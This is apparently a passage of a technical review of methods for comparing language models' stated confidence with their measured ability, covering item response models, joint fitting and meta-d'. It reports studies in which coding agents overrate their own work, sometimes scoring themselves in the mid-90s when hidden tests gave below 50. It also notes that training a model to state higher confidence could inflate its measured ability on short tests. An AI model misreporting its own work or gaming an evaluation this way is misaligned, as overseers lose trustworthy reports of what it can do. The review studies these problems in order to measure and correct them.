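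A third approach bypasses the model's statements by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict success from the model's internal activations before it writes anything. According to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), activations predict a model's success better than human difficulty ratings do. Kale found that probes also nearly halved calibration error on factual and logic questions compared with the stated confidence of open models. But a probe learns from graded answers, which the model never sees. It measures how much information about success the activations contain, rather than the model's own prediction of its ability.

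### Three experiments on in-advance confidence

Barkan and colleagues ran the most thorough study of models' confidence before they attempt a task, testing Llama, GPT and Claude models. The newest were Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and GPT-5.1 (November 2025), so the results are more than a year behind the current models.

The first experiment used the 1,140 short Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model estimated its percentage chance of solving every task and attempted the tasks separately. The instructions warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most discriminated better than chance between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have higher AUROC, but most Claude models still discriminated less well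 than several Llama and GPT models. Neither the Llama nor the GPT family improved with capability.

The second experiment, the series of one-dollar contracts described earlier, tested whether models learn from failure. The researchers took 271 BigCodeBench tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. For the two newest models, they replaced tasks that didn't fit this pattern. Each sequence had nine contracts, and they used all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of the two kinds of task. For each contract, the model stated its confidence and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether it had succeeded. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

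Some models learned to be more careful. Claude Sonnet 3.5 (the October 2024 version) soon accepted fewer contracts, and by the fifth it was accepting about half, which is the ideal rate. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) became much more profitable, while GPT-4.1 (April 2025) hardly changed and made almost nothing. But AUROC improved only slightly, even in the models that became more profitable. They earned more mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, and choosing better ones contributed much less.

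Stated confidence fell less than the acceptance rate, and every model's average remained above 50%. To explain the difference, Barkan and colleagues estimated the confidence p at which each model was indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value that a model places on winnings of w dollars, then at that point

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

All the models were risk-averse, so p was above the break-even chance of 50%. Someone who saw only Sonnet 3.5's later decisions could have concluded that it was no longer overconfident.

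The choice of tasks makes these data poorly suited to estimating ability. The experiment kept only tasks that every model solved or every model failed, so any ability between the difficulties of those two groups fits the results about equally well. Leaving out the other tasks also makes it easier to tell solved tasks from failed ones, so the AUROC values are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary mix of tasks.

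In the third experiment, ten models worked as agents on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in software projects. They could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated their chance of success after each call and again after submitting their work. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o (May 2024) became substantially less overconfident, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with the task. Four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submission than after the first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

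The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting point. The models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve. Their confidence on tasks they went on to fail rose more slowly but kept rising, and the difference shrank.

When Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model watch the work, confidence fell instead. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it dropped slightly further on tasks that the agent solved. Models may judge work more favourably when they are doing it than when they are watching it. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't establish this.

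### Coding agents that score their own work

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer models by asking coding agents to rate their own work from 0 to 100. The agents had to rewrite a program from scratch, given only a working copy and its documentation, and hidden tests then scored the result. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (both 2026) overrated their work by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol (also 2026) sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

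Opus 5 may simply have had an easier test. It scored 96.8% on average, against Sol's 82.0%, so it had little room to overrate itself. On one program where both models did badly, each predicted a score of around 70, but the true scores were 7 and 14.5. This looks like the hard-easy effect again.

The question also changed between the two pairs of models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to give a score as part of the original task, based on their "own sense of effort", which a model could read as how hard it had tried. Opus 5 and Sol answered a follow-up question about how well they had done. The study therefore can't show whether newer Claude models are more modest or the second question leads to lower scores.

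Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both from September 2026, but asked them to predict their running time instead of their success. Most of the predicted times were too long.

### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Asking a model about things other than its confidence may be more informative. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked 12 models to rate six other aspects of a task from 1 to 10 after attempting it. Three concerned competence: the effort the task required, how well the model understood it and its ability to do it. The others were pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals. Across 38 tasks, effort and ability usually separated successes from failures better than confidence did, while pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance added little.

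On the standard tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 AUROC points for the commercial models and 8.4 for the open ones. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best rating after seeing the results, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck. But effort also added the most information when they combined each rating with confidence, so the finding doesn't rest only on that choice.

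Effort ratings can't replace confidence in a joint model. No effort rating inherently means a 50% chance of success, so an analyst has to use the results to estimate the chance that each rating corresponds to. The average forecast then matches the average result by construction, which removes any overconfidence from the data. Effort ratings could help predict which items a model will fail, but they can't measure the model's estimate of its own ability.

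### Training a model to assess itself

Training can improve a model's self-assessment, but it can also change the ability being assessed. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models from the Qwen3 (April 2025) and OLMo 2 (November 2024) families to decide whether to attempt a question or delegate it to a stronger system. They first had each model attempt every question five times. In mathematics, they counted attempting a question as the correct decision if at least one of the five answers had been right.

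The simplest method, training the models to reproduce the correct decisions, left them on average with 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning, which let the models reason briefly and rewarded correct decisions, left average performance intact. It also raised the quality of Qwen3-4B's decisions in mathematics from 0.51 to 0.80, on a measure that weights both kinds of decision equally and has a maximum of 1.

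Yang and colleagues detected the damage by testing every model again after training. One model trained only on the decisions matched the original labels more and more closely as its ability declined, so it was predicting the success of its former version. With reinforcement learning, only 4.5% of the labels changed, less than the 5.4% expected from chance variation between attempts.

The results also show that a model can attempt about as many questions as it can solve while often misjudging which ones it can solve. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, but 21% of its decisions about whether to attempt a question were wrong.

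Yang and colleagues found that models performed about as well when they gave the decision before the reasoning as when they reasoned first, so the trained models don't seem to depend on solving the task in their reasoning before they decide.

Agents can also learn a cruder shortcut, that long attempts tend to fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, training raised the AUROC of an agent's confidence from 0.517 to 0.722 in a text game about household chores. A formula that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the agent's text reached 0.787. After controlling for those two factors, the trained agent's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.626, so the agent had learned more than the shortcut.

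### Matching predictions to results

A joint model compares confidence with ability, so it has to use results for the same event that the model was predicting.

| Prediction | What it refers to | Result to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| In-advance percentage | A future attempt | Success rate over several fresh attempts |
| Percentage during the work | This attempt, given progress so far | Outcome of the same attempt |
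| After-the-fact percentage | This answer | Grade of the same answer |
| Decision to accept or decline | Whether confidence passes a threshold | Success rate, with the threshold estimated too |
| Predicted total | Sum of the chances on all items | Number solved |
| Score for own work | Quality of this piece of work | Share of hidden tests passed |

A single attempt is a valid but noisy check on a percentage predicted in advance. In *Blind Spots*, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success on the same task. In 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. With only one attempt each, there would have been about a one-in-five chance that both failed and looked equally wrong.

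Confidence stated after an attempt doesn't fit the simple confidence line, which assigns one confidence to each difficulty. A model that can recognise its mistakes will state different confidences for right and wrong answers to equally difficult items, so the joint model has to account for whether each answer was right. A score for the quality of the work isn't a probability of success, since an agent that gives itself 86 may be certain that it has failed some of the tests.

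The prediction and the ability estimate must also refer to the same number of attempts. Under the Rasch model, a test-taker has a 50% chance of solving an item at its own ability level in one attempt, and a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. The five-attempt chance falls to 50% only on items about 1.9 units harder. A model that correctly predicts whether it will succeed at least once in five attempts will therefore appear to have an ability gap of +1.9 if an analyst compares its predictions with its single-attempt ability.

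The prediction question should also match the attempt on whether the model can reason before answering. In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off for both the prediction and the attempt, but the question mentioned only "a single attempt". A reasoning model might have predicted how it would do with reasoning on, in which case part of its overconfidence came from misunderstanding the test. In their second experiment, they told the model in the question that there would be no chain of thought.

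Even when the event and the conditions match, the wording of the question can change α, and therefore self-predicted ability, without changing ability itself. To compare ability gaps across models, researchers need to ask every model the question in the same words. If they use several wordings, they can estimate a separate α for each and see how much of the gap depends on the wording.

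## How can results and self-predictions be fitted in one model?

Once predictions and results refer to the same event, an analyst can write one equation for the results and another for the predictions, with some unknowns shared between them. The Rasch or 2PL formula works for the results. The equation for confidence is harder to choose because it determines how far a test-taker's confidence can differ from its real chance of success. The strictest published approach allows no difference. Two looser approaches allow some, but they come from research on people.

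### One expected value for both

A language model that answers a multiple-choice question assigns a probability to each option. Some models' interfaces reveal these probabilities and others return only an answer. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, put both kinds of model on one scale by treating the probability of the correct option as a finer version of the right-or-wrong score. Both depend on the same 2PL curve:

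μᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.702 × aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here i labels the language model and j the item. As before, θᵢ is ability, bⱼ is difficulty and aⱼ is the item slope. The constant 1.702 is a convention that brings the curve close to one based on the normal distribution. If the model answers the item R times and gets K answers right, and if Q is the probability it assigns to the correct option, then

expected value of K = R × μᵢⱼ

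expected value of Q = μᵢⱼ

To estimate the parameters, Takayama and Shimizu minimise

−Σ [q × log μᵢⱼ + (1 − q) × log(1 − μᵢⱼ)]

where q is 0 or 1 for a graded answer and anything in between for a probability. For graded answers this is the ordinary likelihood. For probabilities it is only a working criterion, but it still leads towards the right parameter values as the data grow, provided that the expected values are correct.

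Suppose the correct option is A, and a model assigns 90% to B and 5% to A. The method records 5%, though the model might well state 90% if asked how confident it was in its answer. The analyst needs the answer key to know which probability to record, so the recorded number isn't the model's judgement of its own success. A confident mistake lowers the estimate of ability, and no parameter in the equations could represent overconfidence. Takayama and Shimizu warn against substituting stated confidence for this probability without checking what it means and whether it has the same expected value.

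Fitting a single Rasch curve to both a model's results and its stated confidences can give an ability estimate that matches neither its actual ability nor its self-predicted ability. The model from the three-test example has ability 1 and the confidence line logit c = 1 − 0.5b, so its self-predicted ability is 2. If an analyst fits one curve to its results and confidences on items of difficulty −1, 0 and 3, with equal weight for both, the estimated ability is about 1.25.

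Option probabilities vary less than right-or-wrong answers, so they make the estimates more precise when used as intended. In simulations with 100 items, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that gave only answers. Adding 50 models that gave probabilities reduced the errors in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 that gave only answers. When they started with models that gave probabilities and added models that gave only answers, the errors at first increased, because the method gives every observation equal weight, however noisy it is.

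These simulations assume that answers and probabilities have the same expected value, but in real data they didn't. Takayama and Shimizu combined two public leaderboards for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. Of 6,544 models, 22 appeared on both, and their estimated abilities tended to be higher from graded answers than from probabilities. A model that assigns 60% to the correct option on every question, and always picks the most probable option, will average 60% when scored by probability and 100% when scored by its answers. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into answers by picking the most probable option, the average came much closer to the accuracy on the other leaderboard. Two measures of ability can therefore have different expected values even when neither is a self-prediction.

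### A shared ability with reporting bias

A looser equation gives each test-taker a bias. Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, applied one to an FBI study of 169 fingerprint examiners. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, judged whether the two prints came from the same source, and rated the difficulty of the comparison on a five-point scale from "obvious" to "very difficult". The results follow the Rasch model. An examiner's tendency to report difficulty depends on the same θ and b:

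tendency to report difficulty = g(θᵢ − bⱼ) + hᵢ + fⱼ

Four thresholds turn this tendency into probabilities for the five ratings. The coefficient g measures how strongly ratings depend on the log-odds of success, and it is negative if people find a comparison easier when they are more likely to get it right. A positive hᵢ means that examiner i reports more difficulty than others with the same log-odds would. A positive fⱼ means that pair j is rated as more difficult than its results would suggest. The structure comes from David Thissen, who used it in 1983 to model the logarithm of response time.

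Adding the ratings hardly changed the estimates of ability or difficulty, though the ability estimates moved slightly towards zero. Luby and colleagues explain that h and f absorb the variation in the ratings, so the ratings have little influence on anything else. Many examiners had a reporting bias clearly different from zero, but it showed no relation to their ability, so those who found the work harder were not worse at it. Examiners tended to overrate the difficulty of moderately difficult pairs and underrate the difficulty of pairs that almost everyone got right or almost everyone got wrong.

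Examiners called the comparison inconclusive in 4,907 of 17,121 responses, which Luby and colleagues treated as missing at random. If examiners chose "inconclusive" when they were unsure, the analysis left out many of the cases where knowing one's limits matters most, so it can show less about their self-knowledge.

The same equation works for confidence if the sign of g is reversed:

logit cᵢⱼ = g(θᵢ − bⱼ) + hᵢ + fⱼ

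Now a positive h means overconfidence. If the item terms f average out to zero, the equation becomes a confidence line with intercept α = gθ + h and slope κ = g. The line crosses 50% at θ + h/g, so the ability gap is h/g. For the model in the example, g and h are both 0.5, which gives the correct gap of +1. But the data alone don't determine g, h and f separately, so their estimated values depend partly on the priors.

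Using a single g for all language models looks wrong, because those that Michael and colleagues tested differed widely in how closely their confidence followed difficulty. A single g may be reasonable for professionals with the same training.

### A separate self-ability

Instead of a reporting bias, Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers (2023), in *Differentiating Mental Models of Self and Others*, give each person a perceived ability, which may differ from the real one, and a perceived difficulty for each task. In the notation used here,

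perceived ability: θˢᵢ ~ Normal(θᵢ, σᵢ)

perceived difficulty: bˢᵢⱼ ~ Normal(γbⱼ + λ, ωᵢ)

predicted log-odds of success = θˢᵢ − bˢᵢⱼ

Normal(m, s) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Perceived ability scatters around real ability, and perceived difficulty scatters around a linear function of real difficulty. If γ is below 1, people see less difference between easy and hard tasks than there is. If λ is positive, every task seems harder than it is and people predict scores that are too low. The standard deviations σ and ω can differ from person to person.

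Collecting the terms gives another confidence line, with α = θˢ − λ and κ = γ. Self-predicted ability is then (θˢ − λ)/γ, which is not the same as perceived ability. With γ = 0.5, someone with a perceived ability of 1 and λ = 0 has the same line as someone with a perceived ability of 2 and λ = 1, and both match the line in the example. The predictions alone can't distinguish these two cases, so Kumar and colleagues assume that γ and λ are the same for everyone and that perceived ability centres on real ability. The model therefore attributes the average error to difficulty and each person's departure from that average to perceived ability.

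Two online experiments, with 68 and 128 people, tested the model. Participants sorted 16 sets of 12 animal photographs, choosing among four species or breeds in each set. After every set, they looked at the photographs again and estimated how many they had got right. The equations above therefore describe sets of photographs, and a further step converts the predicted probability into a score from 0 to 12.

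Unlike most language models, these people were underconfident. Their average estimate was 1.41 items too low in the first experiment. In the second, it was 1.41 items too low among participants who learned their scores after each set and 1.54 too low among those who did not. Errors of 1.41 and 1.54 items correspond to calibration gaps of about −12 and −13 percentage points. Of the 196 participants, 169 underestimated themselves more often than they overestimated, and 19 did the opposite. But people tended to overestimate themselves on the sets where they scored lowest, which is consistent with the hard-easy effect.

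In the second experiment, participants also estimated the scores of one earlier participant. Half of the participants learned that person's real score after each set. Kumar and colleagues compared three accounts of how people make such estimates by testing how well each predicted the estimates of participants who got this feedback.

| Account | Other person's ability | Difficulty for the other person | Mean squared error | Correlation |
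|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiated by ability | Own perceived ability plus a difference δ | Same as for oneself | 8.9 | 0.39 |
| Fully differentiated | Unrelated to one's own | Unrelated to one's own | 16.0 | 0.15 |
| Undifferentiated | Same as one's own | Same as for oneself | 10.6 | 0.26 |

In the account that fits best, δ starts near zero and changes as the other person's scores come in. If a participant scores 7 on a set that felt hard and Akira scores 9 on it, Akira is probably better, and the participant's next prediction for Akira goes up. The difference in squared error between this account and the undifferentiated one is small compared with the variation between participants. A better reason to reject the undifferentiated account is that it can't explain how participants learned to tell strong performers from weak ones within a few sets.

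People therefore seem to judge how difficult an item is for everyone, then adjust that judgement for the individual. If language models predict their own success in the same way, a model's overall confidence may reflect its own ability, while the variation in its confidence from item to item may reflect only how difficult the items are in general.

Kumar and colleagues took the idea of describing self-assessment with an item response formula from Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*. The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate how well they did. Jansen and colleagues model a person who starts with a belief about their ability, notices which answers seem right and updates the belief accordingly. The person may be mistaken about an answer, with probability ε:

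P(answer seems right) = (1 − ε) × P(right) + ε × P(wrong)

The Rasch formula, with an allowance for lucky guesses, gives the probabilities of being right and wrong. Even if ε is the same for everyone, low scorers will overestimate themselves because prior expectations pull their estimates upwards, as Moore and Healy described. To find out whether low scorers are also worse at recognising their mistakes, Jansen and colleagues repeated two classic studies with about 3,500 people in each. On 20 grammar questions, participants averaged 10.2 correct and estimated 12.5. On 20 logic questions, they averaged 9.5 and estimated 10.9.

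The model fitted better if ε fell as the score rose. In grammar it fell from 0.45 for a score of zero to 0.35 for a perfect score, and in logic from 0.50, which is pure guessing, to 0.35. The statistical evidence for this is strong because the samples are large, but letting ε vary reduced the squared error by only 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logic, so a special deficit in low scorers isn't needed to explain most of the pattern. The analysis also used only one estimated total per person, so it couldn't have fitted a separate confidence line for each person. The later experiments collected 16 estimates per person, which makes it possible to measure individual biases.

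### The version for language models

Written as confidence lines, the published models turn out to be close relatives.

| Specification | logit c, leaving out noise and item terms | Slope | Ability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expected value (equal item slopes) | θᵢ − bⱼ | 1 for everyone | Always 0 |
| Reporting bias | gθᵢ + hᵢ − gbⱼ | g for everyone | hᵢ/g |
| Separate self-ability | θˢᵢ − λ − γbⱼ | γ for everyone | (θˢᵢ − λ)/γ − θᵢ |
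| Language-model version | αᵢ − κᵢbⱼ | κᵢ for each model | αᵢ/κᵢ − θᵢ |

Reporting bias and separate self-ability allow exactly the same lines, with an intercept for each person and one slope for all. They differ in how they explain the lines and in what they assume about noise. Language models need the extra freedom of individual slopes. A full specification is:

results: logit P(yᵢⱼ = 1) = θᵢ − bⱼ

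confidence: logit cᵢⱼ = αᵢ − κᵢbⱼ + fⱼ + eᵢⱼ, where eᵢⱼ ~ Normal(0, τᵢ)

models: (θᵢ, αᵢ, log κᵢ) ~ multivariate normal with means m and covariances Σ

items: bⱼ ~ Normal(0, s) and fⱼ ~ Normal(0, u)

Here yᵢⱼ is the result of model i on item j. The term fⱼ accounts for items that look easier or harder to models in general than they are. The error eᵢⱼ is whatever remains, and τᵢ is its typical size for model i. Using the logarithm of κ keeps the slope positive, which assumes that confidence falls as items get harder. The standard deviations of item difficulty and of fⱼ are s and u. The matrix Σ describes how θ, α and log κ vary and correlate across language models.

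The template is Wim van der Linden's hierarchical model of accuracy and speed in human tests. *A heteroscedastic hidden Markov mixture model for responses and categorized response times* (Molenaar, Rózsa and Bolsinova, 2019) explains that it gives each person an ability to account for their answers and a speed to account for their response times. The model assumes that once both are known, a person's time on an item gives no further information about whether the answer is right. The version above makes the same assumption about confidence. This assumption would fail if a language model were more confident on the items it unexpectedly solves, and that failure would be evidence of individual self-knowledge. If the language model states its confidence after attempting an item, the equation also needs a term that depends on yᵢⱼ.

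Researchers have used most of the components separately. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) fits a Rasch model with hierarchical priors to coding agents' results. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) estimates correlated intercepts and slopes for people's probability judgements in log-odds, but its regression predicts the truth from the judgement, not the judgement from difficulty. For language models, the closest work is by Chen and colleagues, who first estimate Rasch difficulties and then compare the models' confidence with them.

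The main constraint is the small number of language models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) points out that human tests typically have thousands of test-takers, while AI evaluations have many items and few models. It therefore places priors on the item parameters and checks the result by fitting the formula separately to each half of the models. The correlations in Σ are even harder to estimate with so few models. If 20 models show a correlation of 0.5 between ability and α, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, even if the analyst knows both quantities exactly for each model. Versions of one developer's model are also not independent test-takers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

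### Recovering ability and self-predicted ability

The three-test example shows how the estimation works when the difficulties are known. The percentages in the table are those the three testers observed.

| Item difficulty | Solved | Log-odds of success | Log-odds plus difficulty | Stated | Log-odds of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 1.99 | 0.99 | 82% | 1.52 |
| 0 | 73% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 73% | 0.99 |
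| 3 | 12% | −1.99 | 1.01 | 38% | −0.49 |

Under the Rasch model, ability equals the log-odds of success plus difficulty. This sum is about 1 in every row, so θ = 1. The log-odds of confidence fall by 2.01 between difficulty −1 and difficulty 3, so the slope κ is 2.01/4 = 0.50. At difficulty 0, the log-odds of confidence are 0.99, so α is about 1. Self-predicted ability is therefore α/κ = 1/0.50 = 2, and the ability gap is 2 − 1 = +1. The three testers disagreed about whether the AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, but one ability and one confidence line fit all their data.

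Real estimates have error. Suppose each tester used 100 items, and the model's confidences scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The standard error would be about 0.16 for ability and 0.15 for self-predicted ability, so the 95% interval for the gap would run from about +0.6 to +1.4. If the line were much flatter (say κ = 0.1) but crossed 50% at the same point, the standard error of self-predicted ability would rise to 0.73.

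Such flat lines occur in practice. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six language models tried to identify an answer by its author's age. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88%, with a standard deviation of only 5.2 points. If confidence is 88% at difficulty 0, a slope of 0.1 puts self-predicted ability at about 20, and a slope of 0.05 puts it at about 40. No realistic data could distinguish these slopes, and neither ability estimate is meaningful on a scale where most items lie between −3 and 3. Three of the other models were more confident when they were wrong, which may mean that their confidence didn't fall with difficulty at all.

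Takayama and Shimizu had the same problem with items. In their calculations, an item's difficulty is also a ratio, and it became unstable when the item's slope was close to zero. For language models with a flat confidence line, it is better to leave out self-predicted ability and report the confidence on the line at a few difficulties within the tested range, such as 90% at difficulty −1 and 87% at difficulty 2.

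### Confidences of 100% and round numbers

In the confidence equation, log-odds vary smoothly, but the confidences that models state cluster on a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its reports. GPT-5.2 stated 95 on 42% of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of them, although only 79% of those answers were right.

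A confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the formula can't use it directly. A common fix is to replace it with a slightly lower value, but that value is arbitrary and affects the estimate. Suppose a model states 100% on items of difficulty 0 and 80% on items of difficulty 2. Replacing 100% with 99% gives a self-predicted ability of 2.9, and replacing it with 99.9% gives 2.5. The more often a model states 100%, the more its estimated line depends on the replacement value.

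The fractional-response criterion avoids this. An analyst can use it for the confidence line alone by setting q to the stated confidence and logit μ to α − κb. It handles confidences of 0 and 1 without adjustment, and it estimates α and κ separately from ability, so the model can still represent overconfidence. The resulting line describes average confidence rather than average log-odds, and it is still undefined if every confidence is 100%.

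Another solution treats each report as a rounded version of an underlying confidence. If a model uses only 90, 95 and 100 at the top of the scale, a report of 95% means that the underlying confidence was somewhere between 92.5% and 97.5%. In log-odds these limits are 2.51 and 3.66, so

P(report is 95%) = Φ((3.66 − α + κb)/τ) − Φ((2.51 − α + κb)/τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the item term is left out for simplicity. A report of 100% means anything above 97.5%. The analyst has to fix the limits in advance. In the fingerprint study the thresholds between ratings could take whatever values fitted best, because a rating of "medium" has no natural probability. With confidence, free thresholds would discard the information that 50% means an even chance, and self-predicted ability would lose its definition.

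Rounding doesn't fully explain why a model favours one number, though. Dai and Wang think that the number is partly a default. An analyst can allow for this by including the probability that a model states its default regardless of the item, and estimating the line from the remaining variation. Asking for predictions on a scale from 0 to 20, instead of the usual 0 to 100, may also help. Relative to its task performance, every model that Dai and Wang tested was somewhat better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on the 0 to 20 scale.

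### Fitting in one stage or two

In a one-stage fit, the software chooses all the parameters together so as to maximise

log-likelihood of the results + log-likelihood of the confidences

usually with the priors added. Because the difficulties bⱼ appear in both parts, the confidences help to estimate them. This is attractive when there are few models. If 20 models attempt an item once each, their results alone can't give its difficulty a standard error below about 0.45, even if the analyst knows all their abilities.

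Misplaced confidence can also distort the difficulty estimates. For example, an item has difficulty 2 but looks like an item of difficulty 0. Twenty models of ability 2 attempt it, and ten succeed. Their confidence lines have a slope of 0.5, and their confidences scatter around those lines with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without the item term f, a one-stage fit estimates the difficulty at about 0.3. A later model that took only items like this one and solved half of them would get an ability of 0.3 instead of 2. The confidences have this much influence because the likelihood gives more weight to values that scatter less, even when they are consistently wrong.

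Including f largely solves this problem, because the misleading appearance then affects the estimate of f rather than the estimate of difficulty. But the confidences also contribute much less to the estimate of difficulty, which was the reason for fitting everything together. In the fingerprint study, for example, the ratings didn't distort the estimates of ability, but they didn't improve them much either.

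Confidence can also affect the ability estimate through the correlations in Σ. Suppose ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across language models, and a correlation of 0.6 with α. A new model solves one of five items of difficulty 0. Its results and the distribution of abilities together give an estimate of −0.68. If its α is two standard deviations above average, a one-stage fit raises that estimate to +0.13. With 20 successes on 100 such items, the estimate is −1.31 without α and −1.17 with it, so the effect shrinks as results accumulate. On a short test, a developer could raise a model's measured ability by training it to state higher confidence.

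A two-stage fit prevents this. The analyst estimates ability and difficulty from the results alone, then holds them fixed while fitting the confidence lines. Kumar and colleagues estimated people's abilities and the difficulty of each set from the scores, then treated those estimates as data when they analysed the self-assessments.

Treating estimated difficulties as data makes the confidence line look flatter than it is, because the estimates contain errors. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly what 20 models would give, the slope shrinks to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of its true value. In the example, κ would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. If the average difficulty is 0, α stays at 1, so self-predicted ability would rise from 2 to 2.5 and the ability gap would grow from +1 to +1.5, which would look like extra overconfidence.

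Estimates from a hierarchical model largely avoid the flattening, because the model has already moved the noisy difficulties towards the average. Kumar and colleagues used such estimates. The second stage still treats them as exact, so its intervals are too narrow. Repeating both stages on resampled data gives more realistic intervals without bringing back the flattening. The flattening returns if the lines are instead fitted to many plausible sets of difficulties drawn from the first stage, because every set contains random errors unrelated to the confidences.

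Fitting the data both ways is worthwhile because it shows whether the confidences change the ability estimates. If the estimates agree, as they did for the fingerprint examiners, the one-stage fit is better because its estimate of the ability gap accounts for uncertainty about difficulty. If they disagree, an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should use the estimate from results alone.

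## What do signal-detection models of confidence add?

The joint models described so far are built around items that differ in difficulty. Psychologists who study perception use a second family of models, built around one task repeated many times. In a typical experiment, a person sees two patches of dots, says which has more dots and rates their confidence, and repeats this several hundred times. The models come from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from their tendency to favour one answer. Researchers apply the theory to confidence by comparing how well test-takers can tell their right answers from their wrong ones with how well they do the task itself.

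### From d′ to meta-d′

Suppose a language model reads sentences and classifies each one as positive or negative. Its hit rate is the share of positive sentences that it calls positive. Its false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. Its sensitivity in the task is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2.

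The formula assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of internal evidence, which is normally distributed with the same variance for both kinds of sentence. The model answers "positive" when the evidence passes a cut-off, called the criterion, and d′ is the distance between the average evidence for each kind. A model that calls almost everything positive has an extreme criterion, but its d′ can still be high.

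For every possible confidence cut-off, the second-level ROC curve plots the share of right answers with confidence above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers with confidence above it. The area under this curve is the AUROC of after-the-fact confidence.

AUROC depends on d′ even for an ideal observer, which bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its answer and is more confident the further that evidence lies from the criterion. If the observer has no bias towards either answer, d′ alone determines its AUROC.

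| d′ | Share correct | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Each of these observers uses all the information it has. The weakest has the lowest AUROC because the evidence for its right answers is often as weak as the evidence for its wrong ones. A researcher who compared two language models by AUROC could therefore mistake a difference in ability for a difference in self-monitoring.

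Meta-d′ is meant to prevent this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. For example, the model with a d′ of 2 rates its confidence as high on 59% of its right answers and 31% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer with the same d′ that gave high ratings to 59% of its right answers would give them to only 14% of its wrong ones. To produce the model's percentages, an ideal observer would need a d′ of 1.2, so the model's meta-d′ is 1.2. Its M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, is 1.2/2 = 0.6.

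All three ideal observers in the table have an M-ratio of 1, despite their different abilities. A ratio below 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect only some of the evidence behind the answers. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) simulated an observer with a d′ of 2 and added noise to the evidence for its confidence but not to the evidence for its answers, which lowered the ratio to about 0.64. The ratio can exceed 1 if a test-taker learns something after answering, as a language model might by checking its work.

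### What the hierarchical version pools

Estimating meta-d′ takes a lot of data. With a four-point confidence scale, an analyst must estimate six confidence cut-offs (three for each answer) as well as meta-d′. Someone who completes 50 trials may never give a wrong answer with the highest confidence, which leaves an empty cell in the table of counts. Analysts usually handled this by adding a small number to every cell, but this can bias the estimates when there are few trials.

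HMeta-d, Fleming's hierarchical version of the meta-d′ model, gives the logarithm of each person's M-ratio a distribution shared by the whole group. Using the logarithm gives halving and doubling the ratio equal weight. The confidence cut-offs also have group distributions, but by default the method estimates each person's d′ from that person's answers alone, because people can differ in skill for reasons unrelated to self-monitoring. As in other hierarchical models, pooling steadies the estimates for people with few trials. It also gives people whose own ratio is very uncertain less weight in the group average.

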